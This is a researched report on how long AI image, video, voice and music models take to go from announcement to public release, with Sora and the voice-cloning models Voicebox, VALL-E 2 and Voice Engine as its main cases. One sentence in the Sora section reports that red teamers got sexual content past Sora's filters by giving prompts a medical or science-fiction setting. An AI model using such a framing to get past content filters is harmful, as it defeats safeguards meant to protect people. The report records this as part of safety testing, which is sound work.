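# The gap between announcing and releasing AI image, video, voice and music models

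## What counts as announced and what counts as available

Generative media models are AI systems that produce images, video, speech or music from an instruction, usually a few sentences of text (the prompt). Companies often show what a new model can do before anyone outside can use it. The model may come out weeks, months or years later, or never. Until then, the public has little to judge it by except examples the company picked. One worry is that these demonstrations mislead the public, investors and forecasters about how fast the technology is moving. Testing that requires measuring the wait, which is not straightforward because "launched" can refer to several different days.

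The best-known case is Sora, OpenAI's video generator. OpenAI showed it in February 2024 and opened it to paying customers that December.

### How a prompt becomes a sample

Sora, like many other image and video generators, is a diffusion model. OpenAI's *Creating video from text*, the page that introduced Sora, describes a process that starts with something like static noise and removes the noise over many steps. *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024), an OpenAI technical report from the same day, explains the process in more detail. One network compresses each training video into a smaller numerical form, which OpenAI then cuts into patches that each cover part of the picture for a short stretch of time. The main model receives patches with noise mixed in, along with a text description, and learns to predict the clean patches. To make a new video, the system starts with a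 grid of random patches and applies that prediction repeatedly, guided by the user's prompt. A decoder then turns the cleaned-up grid into pixels.

Speech generators can also start from random noise. Some video and music models instead build their output piece by piece, drawing each piece at random from a set of probabilities. In both cases, a single number called the seed determines the random outcome. In a diffusion model, the seed sets the starting noise. In the piece-by-piece models, it sets the random number generator used for the draws, according to Runware's *Seed*, a vendor's documentation page.

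A sample is one output of such a model. If a user repeats a prompt for a woman walking down a Tokyo street but changes the seed, the model generates a different woman on a different street, and perhaps a worse video. *Reproducibility*, a guide from Hugging Face, which hosts many open models, states that diffusion "generates a different output every time."

*Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024) ran 22,512 prompts through two image models with 1,024 seeds each, producing about 46 million images. Swapping the seed partway through a run made no visible difference, so the starting noise determines most of what appears. Image quality also varied with the seed. Stable Diffusion 2.0 scored 21.60 with its best seed and 31.97 with its worst on FID, a measure of how far a set of generated images lies from real photographs (lower is better).

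Those models are old. Zhang, Liu and Hong (2026), in *Boosting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Core Token Attention-Based Seed Selection*, found the problem in newer ones too, only harder to spot: a bad seed now gives a picture that looks convincing until someone notices the malformed object or the misplaced detail. Their own numbers suggest that the average effect has shrunk, though. They devised a way to rank seeds after the first few steps and finish only the promising ones. On one standard set of prompts this raised ImageReward, an automatic stand-in for human preference, from 0.01 to 0.28 for Stable Diffusion 2.1, but only from 0.8133 to 0.8138 for the more recent Hunyuan-DiT. (A better method of picking might find more to gain.)

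*VisualPrompter* (2025) also reports that benchmark scores hardly changed across five seeds, in a test of two image models on more than a thousand prompts. This is compatible with the 46-million-image study, which compared the extremes of 1,024 seeds and measured image quality rather than whether the picture contained what the prompt asked for. Averaging over a thousand prompts also hides the variation that matters to someone who types one prompt and gets one picture. A launch page consists of individual pictures and clips, so the variation between samples matters more here than the stability of the average.

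In principle, anyone with the same model, prompt, settings and seed can reproduce a sample, but in practice this often fails. Hugging Face warns that an identical seed does not guarantee an identical result, partly because the hardware may use different algorithms from run to run. Google says in its documentation for the video generator Veo, *Generate videos with Veo 3.1 in Gemini API*, that the seed "doesn't guarantee determinism, but slightly improves it." OpenAI published the prompts beside its Sora clips but not the seeds, so users who eventually got access could not rerun the clips to check them and could only generate new samples from the same prompts.

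### Why a video costs so much more than a text reply

A text model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A video model works on all of its tokens at once, and goes back over all of them at every noise-removing step. Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni (2025), in *Video Killed the Energy Budget*, worked out the arithmetic for Wan 2.1, a popular open video model. For a clip of *T* frames, each *H* pixels high and *W* wide, the number of tokens is

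(1 + *T*/4) × (*H*/16) × (*W*/16).

A clip of about five seconds (81 frames at 720 by 1,280 pixels) comes to some 76,500 tokens. At the default of 50 steps, the model makes nearly four million token updates. The computing needed for each step grows faster than the token count because the model relates every token to every other, so doubling the number of frames roughly quadruples the computing, while doubling the number of steps only doubles it. Delavande and colleagues checked these predictions on a single high-end NVIDIA H100 chip and found a close match. The smaller version of Wan took almost seven minutes to make the five-second clip, and the larger version took 31.

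*Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the energy used to generate text and video in one benchmark. An ordinary chat reply used 184 joules on average, while a video used between 26,000 and 1.16 million joules depending on the model, or roughly 140 to 6,300 times as much. Replies from text models that reason at length before answering averaged 4,625 joules, and a video used about 6 to 250 times as much as that. All of these are open models, and Sora or Veo may use different amounts of energy.

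Because generating video is expensive, a company can show a video model well before it can afford to offer it. A launch page needs a few dozen clips, but a public release has to cover every subscriber's requests.

### Five dates

A capability on its way from the laboratory to the public passes through up to five events, each with its own date.

1. It works inside the lab. Outsiders seldom learn when.
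2. The maker announces it, which here means the first public showing, through samples, a paper or a live demonstration.
3. People the maker has chosen get limited access. They may be artists, business partners or red teamers (testers who try to make the system misbehave).
4. It reaches public release: any eligible member of the public can use it, free or paid, in at least one country.
5. It spreads to other regions, and to developers who want to build it into their own products.

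The order can vary, and some of these events may fall on the same day. Which of them has happened depends on who can use the model, and labels are a poor guide to that. OpenAI used "research preview" for the months when only invited people could use Sora. Google also labels Veo 3.1 "Preview", but according to its documentation, it offers the model to developers in general.

Release lag is the number of days from announcement to public release. For Sora the dates run:

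15 February 2024, announced → 9 December 2024, public release (298 days) → 28 February 2025, European Union and Britain (379 days).

Scientific American's *Everything to Know About OpenAI's New Text-to-Video Generator, Sora* confirms the February date and that the public had no access. A post on OpenAI's forum, *Introducing Sora, our text-to-video model*, said the next day that there was no waitlist either. In *Sora is here* (2024), OpenAI opened the product to adults with a paid ChatGPT plan everywhere ChatGPT operated, except the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. That counts as public release because anyone eligible could pay to use it. Sora reached the excluded countries at the end of February 2025, according to The Peninsula's *OpenAI launches Sora video generator in EU, Britain* (2025).

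Counting from limited access gives a less stable answer, because there are several fair ways to measure how long outsiders had Sora before the public did. OpenAI wrote on the day of the announcement that red teamers were getting Sora "today", which again makes 298 days. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024), the safety report that accompanied the release, puts the artists' early access at nine months. It also dates the red teaming of the finished product, as opposed to the bare model, from September 2024, which makes the wait between 70 and 99 days.

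The reasons for measuring from announcement to first public release are mostly practical. Both events are public and are usually recorded on a dated page. Between them, people have heard of a capability but cannot try it, so a demonstration could mislead them. The definition slightly favors the makers, because availability in a single country counts as release.

Other choices suit other questions:

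- Someone who wants to know how far a lab is ahead of what the public can use should start from the day the capability worked internally. The trouble is getting the date. OpenAI did disclose that it first developed its voice-cloning model, Voice Engine, in late 2022, but the disclosure came in *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024), a year and a half later.
- For checking a maker's claims, the start of limited access matters more than public release, provided that the chosen outsiders are free to publish what they find.
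- A film-maker in Paris had no use for the December release of Sora, so 379 days is the right figure there.
- A software company may care only about the day when its programs can call the model.

A product may also reach some regions in a reduced form. Veo is available in the European Union, Britain, Switzerland, the Middle East and North Africa, but Google does not let users there generate videos of children.

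A product can also become unavailable after its release. Sora has been unavailable since 26 April 2026, which shortens the time the public had access to it but does not change its release lag.

### The unit is the capability, not the model

Many models have several capabilities that their makers release separately, so a single release date, as used for Sora above, is not enough for them. OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) introduced a single model that could take in text, audio, images and video and produce text, audio and images. *Faster, Cheaper Multimodality*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, reports that people could use only text and image input and text output at that point. Image output was "coming soon", and speech was due within weeks.

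Users got speech in September, as the advanced voice mode. Live video followed in December, though not in the European Union, according to VentureBeat's *ChatGPT gets screensharing and real time video analysis rivaling Gemini 2*. Image output came last, with OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025), and Enterprise customers and outside developers had to wait a little longer.

| GPT-4o capability, announced 13 May 2024 | Public release | Release lag |
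|---|---|---|
| Text replies | 13 May 2024 | 0 days |
| Advanced voice mode | September 2024 | about 4 months |
| Live video input | December 2024 | about 7 months |
| Image output | 25 March 2025 | 316 days |

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, but that date doesn't show when the model's image generation became available. An average across models that used this date would record a lag of zero days for GPT-4o and miss the lag for image generation, which was longer than Sora's. Voice Engine is a starker example. It supplied the preset voices in ChatGPT from September 2023, while only a few trusted partners could use it to copy a particular person's voice.

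Counting by capability requires deciding how broadly to define each one. If the capability is "making video from text", Sora barely counts as a new announcement, since other models could already do that. If every clip on the launch page is its own capability, the count becomes meaningless. A workable rule is to take what the maker led with in the announcement and describe it so that a user could test it, including the kind of input, the kind of output and any limit the maker stated.

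The lag still depends on which announced capability is counted. OpenAI's main claim in February 2024 was that its model could generate video "up to a minute long" from a text prompt. In December it released a faster model, Sora Turbo, which was limited to 20 seconds and let only a small group of testers upload footage of real people. The lag was 298 days for realistic video from a text prompt, but the December release did not end the lag for minute-long video.

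## Sora from preview to release

OpenAI announced Sora on 15 February 2024 with a page of sample clips and a technical report. On its *Sora* page, OpenAI claimed that the model could make videos up to a minute long while maintaining visual quality and following the prompt. One sample, of a woman walking down a Tokyo street, ran for the full minute. In *Generated Video Gets Real(er)*, DeepLearning.AI admired a clip of two pirate ships fighting inside a cup of coffee, but noticed that the rim of the cup rose out of the waves after the camera had moved past it. OpenAI admitted that a person in a Sora video might bite a cookie and leave no bite mark, and that the model could mix up left and right or lose track of a camera path.

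OpenAI's technical report showed more than the sample page did, including video at 1920 by 1080 pixels and several ways of editing existing footage. The report left out the details of the model, so nobody outside OpenAI could work out what a clip cost to make.

When OpenAI previewed Sora, only red teamers and some artists, designers and filmmakers got access. OpenAI said it was showing the work early to get outside feedback and to give the public "a sense of what AI capabilities are on the horizon." It gave no release date, and its announcement page was inconsistent about whether there would be a release. OpenAI described safety steps it would take "ahead of making Sora available", but also wrote about what it would do "if we deploy the model".

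A month later, Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, discussed the release date in an interview with the Wall Street Journal. She said Sora would come out "definitely this year" and possibly in "a few months", according to Schoon (2024), in *OpenAI's impressive 'Sora' text-to-video AI to be available publicly later this year*. OpenAI released it nearly nine months after the interview, with three weeks left in the year.

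OpenAI executives took questions on Reddit on 31 October 2024, before Sora's release (the date comes from a forum summary, *Reddit AMA with Sam Altman, Kevin Weil, Srinivas Narayanan, and Mark Chen*, 2024). Kevin Weil, the chief product officer, attributed the delay to the "need to perfect the model, get safety/impersonation/other things right, and scale compute", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI CEO*. OpenAI staff had been giving versions of all these reasons since the spring, and some independent evidence supports each.

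### Computing cost

In the March interview, Murati called Sora "much, much more expensive" than DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator (Hetzner, 2024, *Mira Murati admits election misinformation is a concern ahead of OpenAI's Sora*). The team had concentrated on getting the best capability it could and was only then starting to reduce the cost, aiming for one similar to DALL-E's.

The Information, a technology news site, is the source of the one widely repeated figure for Sora's speed, which is that the February system needed more than ten minutes of processing for a one-minute clip. TechCrunch repeated the figure in a story that Awesome Capital (2024) reposted. KrASIA's *OpenAI's Sora is finally here with a Turbo version to boot* says the original model needed ten seconds of processing per second of video. That is the same rate, and quite possibly the same figure divided by sixty, so it shouldn't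 count as a second measurement.

The cost of a Sora clip is also hard to estimate from the ten-minute figure, because OpenAI has not said how many chips worked on each clip. Ten minutes on eight chips costs about eight times as much as ten minutes on one. The larger version of Wan, the open model from the previous section, took 31 minutes to make a five-second clip, but it ran on a single chip, so the longer time does not necessarily mean a higher cost.

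In the system card, OpenAI counted more than 500,000 requests from just over 300 early-access users in nine months. When Sora went on sale, an ordinary subscriber could make up to 50 videos a month, so 10,000 subscribers using their full allowance would have roughly matched the early-access total in one month. OpenAI was offering Sora to every adult with a paid personal plan in most of the world.

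Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also cited computing power in the Reddit session, mentioning "limitations and hard decisions" about how to divide it among projects. He was answering a question about why OpenAI's next models were taking so long, so this is only indirect evidence about Sora. But it suggests that the shortage resulted partly from how OpenAI divided its chips among competing teams.

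### Unfinished quality

The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora is slow enough to grab a snack* describes a private demonstration for Bloomberg while red teamers were still testing the February model. Bloomberg supplied four prompts, and OpenAI made two videos. One prompt asked for a parrot that flies through a Costa Rican jungle and lands on a branch to eat fruit with some monkeys, but the parrot had turned into a monkey by the end of the video.

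OpenAI said its researchers had no time for the other two prompts. The Decoder took this as a hint that generation was slow or immature. That may be right, but the researchers may also just have been busy. Bill Peebles, one of the researchers, would not give a speed but said that a user could "definitely" get a snack while waiting. Two clips are a very small test, but the prompts came from outside the company, so they were harder to prepare for than those on the launch page.

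Artists with longer access had similar trouble. Patrick Cederberg, who worked on the Sora short film *Air Head*, had to generate hundreds of clips to get a usable one, because styles, objects and characters kept changing partway through. The Information reported this in September 2024, and The Decoder summarized the report in *OpenAI's video AI Sora reportedly gets an upgrade*. The Information also reported that OpenAI was already working on a new version that would make longer, better clips faster, and was collecting millions of hours of high-resolution footage to train it.

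Poor quality also makes a model more expensive to use. If a filmmaker needs 200 attempts to get one good clip, that clip costs 200 times as much as a single attempt. At ten minutes per attempt, it also takes 33 hours of processing, or less for clips shorter than a minute. So Weil's "perfect the model" and "scale compute" were partly the same problem.

### Impersonation and elections

More than half the world's population lived in countries that held elections in 2024. Murati told the Journal, when asked whether she would be comfortable releasing Sora before the American vote in November, that "we will not be releasing anything that we don't feel confident on" in terms of its effect on elections. Bloomberg also understood that elections were one reason OpenAI had set no date. In early September OpenAI told CNBC that Sora was still in research because of continuing discussions with policymakers.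 It released Sora 34 days after the American election.

Between September and December, red teamers in nine countries tested more than 15,000 Sora generations. They could get sexual content past the filters by giving a prompt a medical or science-fiction setting, until OpenAI added further protections. They also found gaps in the checks on uploaded pictures and video, including a risk that someone could turn a harmless upload into a deepfake, a fake video of a real person.

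OpenAI built a filter that uses a language model to detect deceptive election content. In a test of about 500 cases built from synthetic prompts, it caught 98% of the deceptive ones, and about 11% of what it flagged was harmless. A separate step rewrote users' prompts to remove the names of public figures. How well these safeguards would have worked against determined users in October 2024 is unknown, since synthetic prompts are probably easier to classify than real attempts at deception.

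### Which reason explains most

Computing cost is probably the best single explanation, mainly because it fits what OpenAI eventually released.

In December, OpenAI released a new version, Sora Turbo, which it described as "significantly faster" than the February model. It warned that this version "often generates unrealistic physics" and struggled with complex actions over long durations, which is close to what it had said ten months before. OpenAI therefore did not wait until the physics was right to release Sora. It also wrote that it was still trying to make the technology "affordable for everyone".

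The election explanation fits the calendar well, but five days before the American vote, Weil was still talking about perfecting the model and finding the computing power to run it, which suggests that the product wasn't finished. OpenAI would have had little reason to finish in July if it had already ruled out releasing before November, and the public record doesn't show whether the election slowed the work in this way. The record does suggest that OpenAI could not have released the December product much earlier, even in a year without elections.

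OpenAI addressed the greatest impersonation risk by letting only a small group of testers upload pictures or footage of real people at launch. It could have imposed the same limit in the summer if nothing else had stood in the way. The timing of the red teaming also suggests that something else delayed the release. Testers did not get the product itself until September, probably because not much of it existed before then.

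The strongest evidence against the cost explanation is that smaller companies sold video generation while OpenAI did not. By September, The Decoder listed four new Chinese systems (Kling, Vidu, Jimeng AI and MiniMax) and two new models from the American company Runway. Kling and Runway's Gen-3 Alpha were both open to ordinary users by July. Their clips lasted only about five or ten seconds, but presumably OpenAI could have offered something similar. Cost therefore explains the delay only because OpenAI also wanted to release something closer to what it had shown and to use much of its computing power for other things. On the eve of the release in December, Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information wrote that the Chinese apps had taken advantage of OpenAI's slowness.

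Several facts that would settle the question remain inside the company. Outsiders don't know the cost of a clip in February or December, the day Sora Turbo was ready, or whether anyone responsible for safety turned down an earlier date. Nor is it clear whether it mattered that Tim Brooks, who co-led the Sora work, left for Google in October. And nearly all the stated reasons come from executives, who may have preferred to talk about elections than about a product they could not yet afford to run. (Murati's remarks about cost are more convincing for this reason, since they did not flatter the company.)

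### The artists' leak

On 26 November 2024, some of the artists in Sora's early-access program opened the model to the public without permission. They put an interface on Hugging Face that passed anyone's prompts to OpenAI's system. It worked for about three hours before OpenAI shut off access for everyone in the program.

In their open letter, they complained that hundreds of artists were testing Sora and giving feedback without pay for a company worth $150 billion, and that OpenAI was using the artists to make Sora look good. They also objected that OpenAI had to approve every video before an artist could share it. OpenAI replied that taking part was voluntary and that artists did not have to give feedback.

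The leak doesn't count as a public release, because OpenAI had not made the public eligible to use Sora. If it did count, Sora's release lag would be 285 days instead of 298. The complaint about approval is more important, because it means the public could not treat the artists' videos as independent evidence of what Sora could do during the months of limited access. A few hundred people knew how often the model failed, but they could publish only what OpenAI approved. The leak let outsiders try the model for themselves for a few hours.

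The system card appeared two weeks later and describes the same program more positively. Some of the feedback did change the product. Artists had said that a visible watermark got in the way of their work, so OpenAI let paying users download videos without one but kept hidden data in the files that marks the videos as AI-made.

### What subscribers got in December

The February column below describes what OpenAI showed, or what journalists reported about it. The December column describes what a customer could buy.

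| | February 2024 preview | Sora Turbo, 9 December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Longest clip | 1 minute | 20 seconds |
| Highest resolution | 1920 × 1080 | 1080p, with lower limits on the cheaper plan |
| Speed | Over 10 minutes for a one-minute clip (reported) | Four 10-second clips in 72 seconds (live demonstration) |
| Monthly limit | Not on sale | Plus: 50 videos at 480p, or fewer at 720p; Pro: ten times the usage |
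| Uploads of people | Could animate still images; OpenAI planned to block celebrity likenesses | Small pilot group only |
| Who could use it | Red teamers and some artists | Adults with ChatGPT Plus or Pro |
| Where | No public access anywhere | Wherever ChatGPT operated, except Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area |
| Sign-ups | No waitlist | Opened, then paused on launch day |

The release, ten months after the preview, preserved the editing tools better than anything else. Users could extend a clip, blend it with another or remix it, all of which OpenAI had shown in the technical report. They also got a storyboard for specifying what should appear at particular moments.

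Maximum clip length fell by two thirds between preview and release. The cut was larger for most customers, because OpenAI reserved the longer durations and higher resolutions for Pro, which cost $200 a month, compared with $20 for Plus. Plus subscribers could use their full allowance of 50 videos only at 480p, which has about a fifth as many pixels as 1080p.

These cuts greatly reduce the computing needed. A one-minute clip at 1080p has three times as many frames as a 20-second clip at the same frame rate, and each frame has about five times as many pixels as one at 480p. If Sora's token count grows with length and resolution as Wan's does, the longer, sharper clip has about 15 times as many tokens and needs more than 15 times the computing, because computing grows faster than the number of tokens.

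Sora Turbo's actual speedup is harder to determine. In the demonstration that KrASIA describes, it made 40 seconds of video in 72 seconds, or 1.8 seconds of processing time per second of video. That is between five and six times as fast as the ten seconds reported for the old model. But the 40 seconds consisted of four ten-second clips made simultaneously. If each clip had its own set of chips, then a single clip still took 72 seconds, only about 1.4 times as fast as the old model. Part of even that gain may come from comparing ten-second clips with a one-minute clip, because short clips need less processing per second of video than long ones.

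Demand exceeded what OpenAI had prepared for, so it stopped creating new Sora accounts on launch day, and some people who had paid for ChatGPT could not get in. Palazzolo had half expected this, writing just before the launch, "who knows how long it'll take" for the model to become widely available. The date of public release is still 9 December, because eligible subscribers did get in that day, but a release date only marks when public access began.

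### Whether OpenAI ever released what it announced

OpenAI released a tool that could generate realistic video from a text prompt, with many of the faults it had admitted to in February. People who had expected roughly this kind of tool from the announcement were right.

The February model never reached the public, because OpenAI replaced it with Sora Turbo. Neither Sora Turbo nor the apps that followed made minute-long videos. Even after OpenAI released Sora 2, the second generation of the model, the limit was 15 seconds on Plus and 25 seconds on Pro, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*.

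Developers came closest to getting the minute-long videos that OpenAI had announced in February 2024. On 12 March 2026, OpenAI let developers using the Sora 2 API generate longer videos and extend existing ones (TechInformed, 2026). The February 2024 page had listed extending a clip as one of the ways Sora could make longer videos, so the lag could arguably be counted as 756 days, if extended clips could reach a full minute. But most people would have understood the original claim to mean a minute-long video from a single prompt, and OpenAI had still not released that by October 2026, more than two and a half years later.

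### Sora 2 and the shutdown

Unlike the first Sora, Sora 2 opened to users on the day OpenAI announced it, 30 September 2025 (OpenAI, *Sora 2 is here*, 2025). It added speech and sound effects and, by OpenAI's account, followed the laws of physics more closely. If a basketball player missed a shot, the ball would now bounce off the backboard, whereas older models tended to move it into the hoop. Sora 2 came with a social app in which people could put themselves and their friends into videos, after recording themselves to prove who they were. OpenAI had kept a similar feature from nearly everyone in December 2024. Its own staff had received the app only the week before its release.

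Access began in the United States and Canada and required an invitation. Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025) adds that the app ran only on iPhones at first and made ten-second clips. OpenAI no longer picked users individually, as it had with the artists, but people still needed an invitation, so it is debatable whether this was a public release on day one. Developers could pay to use the model from 6 October, so the release lag for Sora 2 was between zero and six days, depending on whether invitation-only access counts as a release.

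OpenAI withdrew the December 2024 version of Sora from American users on 13 March 2026, according to its forum notice *Sora 1 Sunset for US users on March 13, 2026*. Eleven days later it said it would end Sora altogether. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* (2026) gives 26 April 2026 as the last day for the website and the app, and 24 September for developers' access. The Sora 2 app was open for 208 days, about three months less than the public had waited for the original Sora.

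The main explanation for discontinuing Sora was again its computing cost. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that Sora was using a lot of computing power while all the leading AI companies were short of it. Heath (2026), in *Why OpenAI killed Sora*, reported that the chips used to make Sora clips were unavailable for OpenAI's coding and business products, where it was trying to catch up with Anthropic. OpenAI also dropped its plan to put Sora inside ChatGPT, along with a $1 billion partnership with Disney that had never been finalized.

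The Wall Street Journal reported that the app peaked at about a million daily users and then fell below 500,000. It also reported that Sora was losing about a million dollars a day, a figure many outlets repeated. Kotaku's *OpenAI's video plagiarism app Sora was reportedly losing $1 million a day* quotes the original sentence, which attributes the loss to a single unnamed person. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day* describes the same sum as what the app cost, although a loss is cost minus revenue. If the reported figure is right and the loss stayed the same as people left, Sora lost about a dollar a day per daily user at the peak and about two dollars after the fall. Two dollars a day is about $60 a month, three times the price of a Plus subscription.

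This doesn't prove that cost caused the delay in 2024, because Sora 2 was a different model, it was free to many of its users, and by 2026 OpenAI had more profitable uses for its chips. Still, it fits Murati's warning two years earlier, since OpenAI had cut the cost of video generation enough to launch it but never enough to keep offering it.

By October 2026 OpenAI was planning to bring Sora back, according to The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora*. Google and xAI had continued with their own video models in the meantime.

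## Voice models withheld over misuse

The safety reasons OpenAI gave for Sora's delay are hard to separate from the cost of running it. Voice cloning, which generates speech in a particular person's voice from a short recording, is a clearer example of companies withholding models over misuse, because the models are small and fairly cheap to run. Between June 2023 and June 2024, Meta, OpenAI and Microsoft each showed a model that could clone a voice from a few seconds of speech, but none gave a release date.

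OpenAI had set the precedent with a text model, GPT-2, which could continue an opening line for several plausible paragraphs. It announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but published only a small version because it worried that people would use the full model for fake news, spam and impersonation. Some researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger for publicity. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, 264 days after the announcement, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

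### How a few seconds of speech can be enough

Older voice cloning systems often needed extra training for each new speaker. Newer ones train on thousands of speakers in advance, then use a short recording as an example of the voice to imitate.

*Voicebox* (Le, Vyas and colleagues, 2023) describes a Meta model trained on 60,000 hours of English audiobooks. The model learned to fill in hidden stretches of the recordings, using the surrounding sound and a transcript of the whole passage. To clone a voice, a user supplies a recording, its transcript and some new text. The model treats the new text as the transcript of a missing final part of the recording, and generates that part with the same voice, speaking style and background noise.

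Microsoft's *VALL-E 2* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) generates speech by continuing a recording. Existing software turns speech into a sequence of numerical codes, and a network is trained to predict the next codes from the earlier ones and the text to be spoken. Given the codes for three seconds of a stranger's voice, the network continues in that voice. OpenAI's Voice Engine uses diffusion, as Sora does, and takes the voice from a 15-second sample.

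Generating speech takes much less computing than generating video. Voicebox could make ten seconds of speech in as little as 0.31 seconds, with some loss of quality, whereas the open video model Wan needed minutes to make a five-second clip. OpenAI also described Voice Engine as a small model. Computing needs are the best single explanation for Sora's delay, but they can't explain much about why these voice models were withheld.

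Voice cloning makes fraud easier because people and some banks treat a familiar voice as proof of identity. A fraudster can take a voice sample from a video or voicemail greeting without the speaker knowing. When OpenAI announced Voice Engine, a commentator for GZERO Media noted that robocalls had already imitated President Biden, and that criminals had called parents pretending to be their children in trouble. The Stack raised concerns about callers using a chief executive's voice to get an employee to do something that helps them. The US Federal Communications Commission had made AI-generated voices in robocalls illegal in February 2024, according to Slator's *OpenAI Cautiously Debuts Multilingual Generative Voice Engine*.

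### Voicebox

Meta announced Voicebox on 16 June 2023. Meta's *Introducing Voicebox* (2023) claimed that the model could match a speaker's style from two seconds of audio.

Le and colleagues used three-second samples for their main English test. Speech-recognition software got 1.9% of the words wrong in Voicebox's output, compared with 5.9% for VALL-E, the predecessor of VALL-E 2, and 2.2% for real recordings, so Voicebox's clones were at least as easy to understand as real speech. Human listeners still rated real speech higher on a scale from 1 to 5, giving it 3.98 for sound quality and 4.01 for similarity to the speaker, compared with 3.78 and 3.71 for Voicebox.

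All of this was audiobook reading. Le and colleagues warned that Voicebox might not transfer well to casual conversation, which has more laughter and more sounds like "um-hmm". So these scores don't show how convincing it would have been in a scam call.

Meta published the paper and some samples but withheld the model and its code "because of the potential risks of misuse". The Independent noted that Meta named no specific harms. The decision was unusual for Meta, whose chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had committed the company to open-source AI, and which had released its LLaMA language models to researchers four months earlier.

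Meta also described a "highly effective classifier" for telling Voicebox's speech from real speech. It made no mistakes in the basic test, but Le and colleagues suspected that the test was too easy, because the classifier could also tell real recordings from the same recordings after they had passed through Voicebox's vocoder, the component that turns the model's output into sound. The classifier was probably detecting traces of the vocoder.

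So the researchers put the real recordings through the vocoder as well and tried again. The classifier was now right 91% of the time when Voicebox had generated 90% of the speech in a clip, and 70% when it had generated 30% (guessing would score 50%). Even in the better case, the published figures imply that the classifier flagged about 13% of the reprocessed real recordings as fake. A bank could not use such a detector, because nearly all its callers are genuine and many of them would be flagged. Someone who cloned voices with a different vocoder might also get past it more easily.

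Withholding the code made less difference than withholding the trained model. Speechify's *Voicebox* (2023), an attempt to rebuild the system from Meta's description, was on GitHub within three days of the announcement. But the code can't clone a voice until someone trains the model on thousands of hours of speech, and it isn't clear that Speechify did. By December, some of Meta's researchers had moved on to a follow-up, *Audiobox* (2023).

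### VALL-E 2 and "human parity"

Chen and colleagues announced in June 2024 that VALL-E 2 was the first system to reach "human parity" at cloning voices it had not heard in training. They defined parity as scoring higher than real recordings on three measures: how accurately speech-recognition software could transcribe the speech, how natural listeners found it, and how similar listeners found it to the sample. This is narrower than the phrase suggests, because it does not require that listeners be unable to tell the clones from the people.

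Twenty listeners, all native speakers of American English, judged 40 test cases from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, and 60 from VCTK, in which people with a wide range of accents read sentences aloud. Each case used a different speaker.

On LibriSpeech, VALL-E 2 matched or exceeded real speech on all three measures. Speech-recognition software got 1.5% of the model's words wrong, against 1.6% for real speech. Listeners rated its naturalness 0.033 points above real speech on a scale from −3 to 3, which is practically a tie. It scored 4.61 out of 5 for similarity to the speaker's voice, against 4.13 for the real speaker.

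A clone could sound more like a person than the person does, probably because listeners compared each clip with one earlier recording. The model copies that recording, while a person's voice varies from one sentence to the next.

VCTK was harder. Two versions of the model took part in the listening test, one that handles the codes singly and one that handles them in pairs. Their similarity scores were:

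| Length of sample | Real speech | VALL-E 2, single codes | VALL-E 2, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 4.47 | 4.42 | 4.47 |
| 5 seconds | 4.53 | 4.28 | 4.14 |
| 10 seconds | 4.74 | 3.95 | 4.26 |

With three-second samples, the best result tied with the real speakers. With longer samples, the real speakers scored higher, perhaps because listeners had more to compare. Both versions scored slightly above real speech for naturalness at every length. Transcripts of the single-code version's speech had an error rate of 0.9% with three-second samples, against 0.3% for real speech. The rate fell to zero when the researchers generated each sentence five times and kept the best attempt, which they chose partly by that same error rate.

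VALL-E 2 reached human parity, as its makers defined it, on audiobook readings but not quite on VCTK, where it never beat real speech on similarity. Chen and colleagues said their conclusion applied only to these two collections. Neither contains phone calls or conversations with someone who knows the speaker well.

Misuse is a less certain explanation for withholding VALL-E 2 than for Voicebox. In *VALL-E Family*, Microsoft describes the model as "purely a research project" and says it has no plans to put it into a product or widen access. Microsoft lists impersonation and fooling voice identification as risks, but does not say they are why it withheld the model. The company may never have meant to sell it. Microsoft also wrote that a version for real-world use should include a way to confirm that speakers approve and a model for detecting the synthetic speech.

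The paper, though, gave other researchers much of what they would need to build their own version. Chen and colleagues trained on 50,000 hours of openly available audiobooks, using 16 NVIDIA V100s, a chip then seven years old. They used open-source components to convert sound into codes and back. They also reported that training on 10,000 hours of speech worked nearly as well as 50,000 on the audiobook test.

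### Voice Engine

Hundreds of thousands of people had probably heard Voice Engine before OpenAI announced it. The sequence, from OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) and a follow-up post that June, runs:

- Late 2022: OpenAI develops the model.
- Summer 2023: it starts demonstrating the technology to senior policymakers around the world.
- September 2023: ChatGPT begins speaking to users through Voice Engine, in preset voices.
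- November 2023: developers can use six preset voices in their own products.
- Late 2023: a small group of partners starts testing the cloning of other voices.
- 29 March 2024: OpenAI announces the cloning to the public.

OpenAI used the same technique for its preset voices, explaining that it had made each of the six developer voices from a 15-second recording of a professional actor. So the public had been listening for months to voices cloned with the actors' agreement. OpenAI withheld only the ability to choose whose voice to clone.

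OpenAI announced Voice Engine with samples and descriptions of its partners' work, but no test scores. Doctors at Lifespan, an American health system, used a video from a school project to restore the voice of a young patient who had lost fluent speech to a brain tumor. HeyGen, which makes video avatars, translated people's speech into other languages while keeping their own voices. These examples suggest that Voice Engine worked outside the laboratory, which audiobook tests can't show, but OpenAI chose both the partners and the examples.

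OpenAI said it withheld the model because of the risk of impersonation, which it called "especially top of mind in an election year". Jeff Harris, a member of OpenAI's product staff, told TechCrunch that the company wanted to understand where the technology was dangerous and have protections in place. Partners had to get explicit consent from the original speaker and tell listeners that the voice was AI-generated. They could not build tools that let individual users create their own voices. OpenAI also watermarked the audio with a hidden signal for tracing where a clip came from.

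OpenAI said any broad release would require a check that the original speaker was knowingly adding their voice, and a "no-go voice list" to block voices too similar to those of prominent people. It had not decided whether it would ever release the model widely.

### The voice that OpenAI did release

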